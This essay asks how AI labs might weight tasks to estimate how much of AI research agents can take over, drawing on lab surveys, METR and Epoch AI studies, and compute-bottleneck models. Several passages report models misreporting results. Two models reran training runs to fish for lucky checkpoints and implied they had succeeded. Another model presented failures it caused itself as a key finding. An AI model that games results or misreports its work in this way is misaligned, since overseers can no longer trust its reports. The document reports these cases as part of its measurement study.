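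Autoflation understates what buyers gain in two other ways. A client who used to order one logo may now order twenty and choose the best, but the index still counts only one. H is also a historical price, so if freelancers use AI to work faster and charge less, the index misses the saving. Autoflation is best for tracking how cheaply agents can do a fixed set of past projects. It can't measure what share of today's freelance market agents could take over, because clients may already be ordering different things.

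### How much has the mix changed inside labs?

In August 2025, Anthropic asked its engineers and researchers how much of their Claude-assisted work nobody would have done otherwise. The average answer was 27%. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so about 16% of all their work was new in this sense. Their examples included nice-to-haves, such as interactive dashboards, and useful but tedious work, such as documentation and tests.

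The 27% is quite rough because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in 20-percentage-point bands, starting with 0–20%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, someone who had done no new work would have counted as 10%, and the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

The jobs that Anthropic staff gave to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, also changed quickly. Over six months, new features rose from 14% of usage to 37%, and design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. This doesn't prove that Anthropic built more features, since engineers may have handed over features they would otherwise have written themselves.

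A single job can shift the weights substantially. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which is about 8,000 working hours. If 20 engineers spent 10,000 hours on other work in the same quarter, this job would make up 44% of the new-mix weight.

Anthropic says the fixes wouldn't have been made without Claude, which suggests that they weren't worth four years of an engineer's time. But an hour of engineering at a lab may be worth much more than the engineer is paid for it, so the fixes could still have been worth more than four years' salary.

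Code volume has the same problem. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic model to estimate that this would raise researchers' output by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, if they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else.

That assumes the new code is as valuable as the old. Kwa thinks some of it may be worth only 5% to 20% as much, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. If six of every eight lines were worth a tenth as much as the rest, the same formula would give a gain of only 1.6 times. Kwa says most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such code, so they wouldn't bother with it unless the code they could write by hand in an hour was worth at least 4% of an hour of core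 work. Kwa's best guess is a 2.5-fold gain, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. For OpenAI's Codex repository, Epoch AI likewise treats the estimated human effort behind the code as only an upper limit on the time saved.

METR thinks a shift to less valuable work may explain why its survey respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value. The gap was smaller than the researchers expected, perhaps because people take on fewer low-value tasks than METR thought or because they didn't distinguish between speed and value when they answered.

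The changing mix also spoiled METR's second productivity experiment. Some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. Some also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that agents do well. The tasks in the experiment therefore represented neither the old mix nor the new one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, which raises the estimated speed-up from 6% to 20%. The adjustment favours large speed-ups by design, so the 20% isn't a best guess.

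In January 2026, agents used by OpenAI's researchers produced mostly research and infrastructure code. By August, their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measures this output in tokens, which are a poor guide to human hours. Researchers who run experiments were also running more of them than at any time since January 2025, but they had more computing power.

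A lab's mix of work can change quickly. On August 7, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. If researchers can redirect that much computing power in a week, weights from the previous year may be badly out of date.

### Which basket to use

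The simplest remedy is to draw tickets from a period before agents did much of the work and to name that period when reporting the score, for example as a share of 2024 engineering hours. For Anthropic, 2024 would be a sensible choice because the amount of code merged per engineer was flat until then. Scores would be comparable across models, but they would gradually become less relevant as the company stopped doing some of that work. Some of the old tickets would also concern systems that no longer exist.

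Chained weights keep the mix of work more current. The evaluator compares this year's agent with last year's on the same mix, updates the mix, makes the next comparison, and adds up the changes. The jump from 54% to 78% would disappear, because each comparison uses only one mix. However, the total can drift. Suppose success on debugging rises by 20 points while debugging has 60% of the weight, which adds 12 points to the score. If success later falls by 20 points while debugging has 20% of the weight, that subtracts only four. The chained score is then eight points higher than at the start, even though the agent performs the same as it did then.

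Statisticians sometimes combine Laspeyres and Paasche price indices by taking their geometric mean, called a Fisher index. In both of METR's examples, this gives exactly the right uplift in value (the square root of 1.33 × 1.5 is 1.41), but only because of the value formula METR chose, which gives documents and pull requests equal importance. In the gold example, the Fisher index would still show a gain of about 40%, although the real gain is tiny.

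A more direct approach is to ask people what the added work is worth. When someone requests a tool, the team could ask how long they would have been willing to spend on it without an agent, and record the answer in the tracker. If the tool would take ten hours by hand and they would have spent at most two, its weight is two. If people would have spent an average of 15 minutes for each hour the team's extra tools would take by hand, those tools would add 50 hours instead of 200, and the score would be 66%.

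People may not judge well how much AI tools are worth to them. METR surveyed technical workers on what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. Some answers exceeded the respondent's entire estimated salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the benefit goes mostly to employers. It suggests asking employers instead, and taking the tools away from some respondents so that their answers have consequences.

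Cunningham proposes an easier experiment: make people spend one or five minutes solving a CAPTCHA before they can give a task to the AI. If someone drops a task because of a five-minute delay, its net value to them was at most five minutes of their time. This would identify the least valuable requests, but finding out which tasks people would still have done by hand would require delays of hours, which few teams would tolerate.

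Reporting both mixes takes almost no extra work if the evaluator has recorded hours for the old mix and estimates for the new one. The evaluator should report the 54% and the 78% together, along with the success rates of 30% and 90%, so that a reader who thinks the extra tools are worth a quarter of their hours can calculate the 66%.

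## Does any weight track how much of AI development agents could take over?

A lab that has settled on a work mix still has to decide what its weighted score should predict. It might want to predict the share of staff labour that agents could replace, or how much faster its research would go if they replaced it. A weight that gives an accurate estimate of the labour share can still give a very inaccurate estimate of the speedup.

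### From a share of labour to research speed

Suppose people work through a project's steps one after another, and agents take over steps that used up a share s of the time. Even if the agents finish those steps instantly, the other steps take as long as before, so

speed-up ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Hour weights gave the agent 20% on the five tickets, which corresponds to a speed-up of at most 1.25. With the agent's help, one engineer would need at least 32 hours for the tickets instead of 40. Counting tickets gave the agent 80%, which would correspond to a speed-up of 5 if it were a share of time, but it is only a share of tickets.

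Errors in s, the share of work agents take over, matter more as agents improve. If the true share is 25% instead of 20%, the limit on the speed-up rises only from 1.25 to 1.33. If it is 95% instead of 90%, the limit doubles from 10 to 20. The actual speed-up is lower than the limit because agents also take time. If they take over 80% of the work but that work still takes a fifth of its original time, including review, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.16), or about 2.8.

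The formula also assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. Suppose eight members of a ten-person team build experiments while the other two choose which to run and judge the results, and everyone is fully busy. If agents take over building the experiments, they replace 80% of the labour. The team becomes five times as fast only if the eight builders can switch to choosing experiments and judging results. If they can't, the other two are still the bottleneck and research goes no faster.

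Scarce computing power lowers the speed-up further. Greenblatt's model, used earlier to value an engineer's hour, gives labour an exponent of 0.55. If agents make the staff five times as productive but the lab gets no more chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 5^0.55, or about 2.4.

That model lets labour stand in for compute fairly easily. A stricter one, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, is

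progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ L + 0.45 ÷ C)

with research labour L and research compute C both equal to 1 today. In this model, no amount of labour can raise progress above 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.2 times, without more compute.

| Labour replaced | Amdahl's limit | Fixed compute, Greenblatt's model | Fixed compute, stricter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

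The two models hardly differ at 20%, but at 95% the choice between them matters more than any plausible error in the weights. Forethought considered an even more extreme case in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), asking five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. It concluded from the interviews that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. With 900 times the labour, Greenblatt's model gives 42 times the progress and the stricter one gives 2.2 times, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

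Cheap agents working in parallel could also raise output in ways that hours spent on past work don't measure. Suppose one idea in 50 works. A team with time to test ten ideas has an 18% chance of finding at least one that works, and a team whose agents test 100 has an 87% chance. The 90 extra tests have no weight in an evaluation built from old tickets, because nobody had time to run them. This effect should be largest for ideas that need few chips to test.

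Hours of agent time don't show how much of AI development agents could take over. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent runtime for every day of human labour. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" per human workday, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure measures runtime, not discoveries or productivity. An agent that fails after eight hours adds a full workday to the total, while one that finishes a person's eight-hour task in 40 minutes adds a twelfth of a day.

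### Work that never becomes a ticket

A ticket usually describes a defined change. Much of the work around it (choosing a research direction, watching training runs, coordinating with other teams, judging results) may leave no ticket. Leaving this work out can overstate or understate how much agents could take over. For example, OpenAI's agents did well at checking training runs, so a score based only on coding tickets would miss some of the labour they can replace.

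Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and spent the time improving its systems instead. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also fell. Agents had apparently taken over coordination work that a ticket tracker might never have recorded, although this evidence is partly anecdotal.

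Judging results seems much harder to hand over to agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a technique for training language models. The target was to match the gain from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved none of that gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training.

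Both models nevertheless implied that they had succeeded. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If the results of ten runs of a useless method follow a bell curve, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand.

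The test covers only one invention, and both models have successors. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper, came closer but still didn't match it. So carrying out an idea was a problem, as well as coming up with one.

### Adding hours to a list of research tasks

Epoch AI's task list for AI research, published in June 2026, covers much of what tickets leave out. OpenAI labels its six categories decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Run" covers monitoring training runs, keeping clusters of chips healthy, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task into smaller ones if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It then rated how far current AI automates each of the more than sixty tasks:

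| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, and a person approves the result |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement. The list doesn't show what share of time each item takes, so an average of the ratings would count writing a summary memo as much as writing the training code.

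Adding time shares would take some care. With sixty tasks, the average task fills about 40 minutes of a 40-hour week, and few people could recall that accurately. METR surveyed technical workers about how they divided their time among activities and how much they used AI for each. That approach would work well for the six broad categories. For the full list, a lab could ask researchers at random moments what they are doing. In 1,000 answers, an average task would come up about 17 times, give or take four. The lab would also need a rule for counting time when a researcher is watching a training run while three agents write code.

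OpenAI's November report has a section on where its researchers spend their time, so labs can evidently collect data of this kind. The harder step is converting a rating into hours saved, because a rating of 4 doesn't mean that AI saves 80% of the time. In the next table, all the numbers are invented, including the ratings:

| Category | Share of time | Rating | Time saved, generous | Time saved, cautious |
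|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 10% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Design | 10% | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| Build | 40% | 4 | 80% | 60% |
| Run | 15% | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| Analyze | 15% | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| Communicate | 10% | 2 | 20% | 10% |

Agents save 51% of the team's time with the generous conversion, for a speed-up of at most 2.0, and about 34% with the cautious one, for a speed-up of at most 1.5. Giving all six categories equal weight would lower the generous figure from 51% to 37%. The conversion matters about as much here as the time shares do, so a lab that measured only the time shares would still have a very uncertain estimate. Recording how long each task takes with AI would be better than converting a rating.

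Even perfectly measured time shares would only describe how people do research now. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write memos for each other, and could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

### What Google DeepMind observed

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that some observers see AI's growing role in labs' research as evidence that full automation is coming. Google DeepMind's experience shows that AI can do a lot of the work without changing the pace of research much.

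Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's AI research, although AI was automating some components with people still involved. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article on the report, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of model capability rose at a steady rate, and the lab attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

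The labour share these figures imply depends heavily on what one counts. Google as a whole says AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. If that were a share of labour, the limit on the speed-up would be 4. If only the 12% of changes that agents handled alone saved any time, and those changes were of average length, the limit would be 1.14, which is much closer to what Google DeepMind found. But the lower limit leaves out any time AI saved on the other 88% of changes, and the true labour share could be well above 12% if compute or slow decisions were holding research back.

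Some jobs do get much faster. Google completed one complex code migration six times as fast as it would have a year earlier. Such a job could dominate a time-weighted score and still have no visible effect on research if researchers weren't waiting for it.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he didn't claim the process runs on its own.

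Both accounts may be right. AI could be a major factor in progress that would otherwise have slowed. Things may also have changed since the report, because the lab released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But releasing models more often isn't the same as improving them faster, and Kavukcuoglu didn't say how large the effect was. The October report is better evidence of how much research had sped up by then.

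### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI's staff have tested agents on their own regular tasks three times in 2026. In February, the researcher Anson Ho tried three tasks, and the agents failed them all (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but even after about 40 comments, Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into the newsletter platform Substack but invented the footnotes.

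The time a task takes a person did not predict well how badly the agents did. Ho guessed that the web interface would take a person several days, while copying the article usually takes two hours. METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a screen visually than for its main software tasks, so an agent with a five-hour horizon on software might have a horizon of a few minutes on web pages.

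A larger set of tasks followed in October. Hong and colleagues warn that the best models' 65% rubric score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, in time or in difficulty, because the agents may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An agent could satisfy most of a rubric and still make the whole experiment useless with a mistake like this.

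Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's general capability index, fell short of the employee standard in the November round.

Suppose an agent fails every item but meets 65% of the rubric on each. It scores zero with pass-or-fail grading and 65% with part marks, whether items are weighted equally or by hours, price or delay. The choice of grading can therefore matter far more than the choice of weight. The share of labour saved is presumably somewhere between those scores, because a flawed draft can help a person who has time to check and repair it.

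The set of tasks also leaves out work that agents have already taken over, so the evaluation can't show how much labour they have replaced. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in, its weight should have been the share of staff time that chart-making used to take.

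### How labs define automated research

Labs have defined their milestones and safety thresholds by task length, whole jobs and research speed, but not by weighted scores. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

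This definition uses human time but doesn't specify a success rate or a share of the work. The phrase "under human direction" allows for a lot of help. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The rough curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's October success rates puts agents' chance of completing a three-day task unaided at about 16%. So OpenAI could meet its definition of an intern and still need people for most long tasks.

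OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when the company must add safeguards, comes closer to measuring speed. In its April 2025 version, one of the critical thresholds for self-improvement is reached when a generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up requires agents to replace at least 80% of the labour. In Greenblatt's model with fixed compute, the same speed-up requires about 95%. A lab whose compute was also growing would reach the threshold with a smaller share.

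Anthropic's 2025 policy instead used a job as the measure, based on whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The company judged this for Claude Opus 4.6 partly by surveying its own staff. People who work with a model every day can account for the supervision it needs and the work not recorded in tickets, but they may misjudge how much time it saves them, as the developers in METR's study did.

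Google DeepMind similarly combines evidence and judgement. *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine learning research as one of the risk domains in the lab's safety framework. The Argon report assesses that risk "holistically", considering both overall acceleration and which components AI can automate.

### The best case for each weight

Hours are the right weight for estimating the share of AI development labour that agents could take over, because no other weight measures labour directly. The sample has to cover everything people do, since hours from a ticket queue alone may give the wrong share. The times should come from people who know the work, and the evaluator has to subtract the time people spend steering the agent and reviewing its output. If an eight-hour task needs an hour of help, the agent frees seven hours.

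For measuring research speed, the days of delay an item causes are more informative than the hours it takes. Suppose one engineer prepares training data for ten days while another spends four days building a test, and the project needs both. An agent that builds the test instantly has a time-weighted score of 4 ÷ 14, or 29%, but the project still takes ten days. If the agent instantly prepares the data instead, its score is 71%, which would imply that the project could be up to 3.5 times as fast, but it still takes four days, which is 2.5 times as fast. Delay weights would credit the agent with the days the project saves, which are zero in the first case and six in the second.

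But these delays can't be added together, just as the delays from two faults that stop the same chips can't be. An agent that did both jobs instantly would save ten days, not six, so the evaluator would have to recalculate the weights after each success. Delay is therefore best used to find the few items that could speed up a project, not to calculate a share of everything a lab does.

Counting items makes most sense when each one interrupts someone for about the same time, regardless of how long the underlying work takes. If a lab merges 100 code changes a day and 88 of them need a person, people have to step in 88 times a day, which can matter a lot when a few senior researchers are the bottleneck. Counts are still a poor measure of labour for a queue like the five tickets.

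Prices are the hardest weight to justify for a lab's own work, since nobody pays for it by the item. They are useful for work the lab could buy from outside, such as graphic design, because they show what it would save by using an agent. Good results on freelance projects don't seem to carry over well to salaried work. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects but didn't meet the employee standard on Epoch AI's tasks. The contrast is large, although Epoch AI's set is small and covers only one organization.

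### A study that could decide between them

A lab could test the weights by using each one to make a prediction in advance. For two weeks, it would sample from everything several teams do, including meetings, decisions and time spent watching runs. Each item would get four weights: a count of one, the hours an engineer familiar with the work would need, a contractor's quote, and the number of days the project would slip if the item were delayed. Agents would then attempt the items that evaluators can reproduce, and staff would estimate the labour saved on the rest.

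The lab would next assign new projects at random to an older or a newer agent. Comparing against projects with no agent would be cleaner, but developers in METR's study held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and a lab's researchers might do the same. Suppose the newer agent raises a team's time-weighted score from 20% to 40% and its unweighted score from 80% to 90%. The time people spend on each project should fall by a quarter if the time-weighted score is right, since their share of the work drops from 80% to 60%, and by half if the unweighted score is right, since their share drops from 20% to 10%.

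The study would need to measure the human hours per finished project and the calendar days until a team reaches a result that the lab specified in advance. This might be a given improvement in a small model at a fixed training cost. Reviewers who don't know which agent a team used should check the results, because agents may overstate them. Every project should also have the same compute budget. Otherwise, teams with the newer agent might take chips from the others, which would make the difference between the agents look larger than it is.

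The number of projects needed depends on how much the predictions differ. If the natural log of project duration has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 24 projects with each agent would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a speed-up of 1.33 from one of 2 at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing 1.2 from 1.33 would take about 350 with each. The lab should therefore choose teams for which the weights give very different predictions, and projects that take days rather than months.

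Doubling the compute for a random half of the projects would show how much compute limits progress. If the extra compute shortens projects and the newer agent doesn't, even a correct labour share would predict research speed at that lab poorly.
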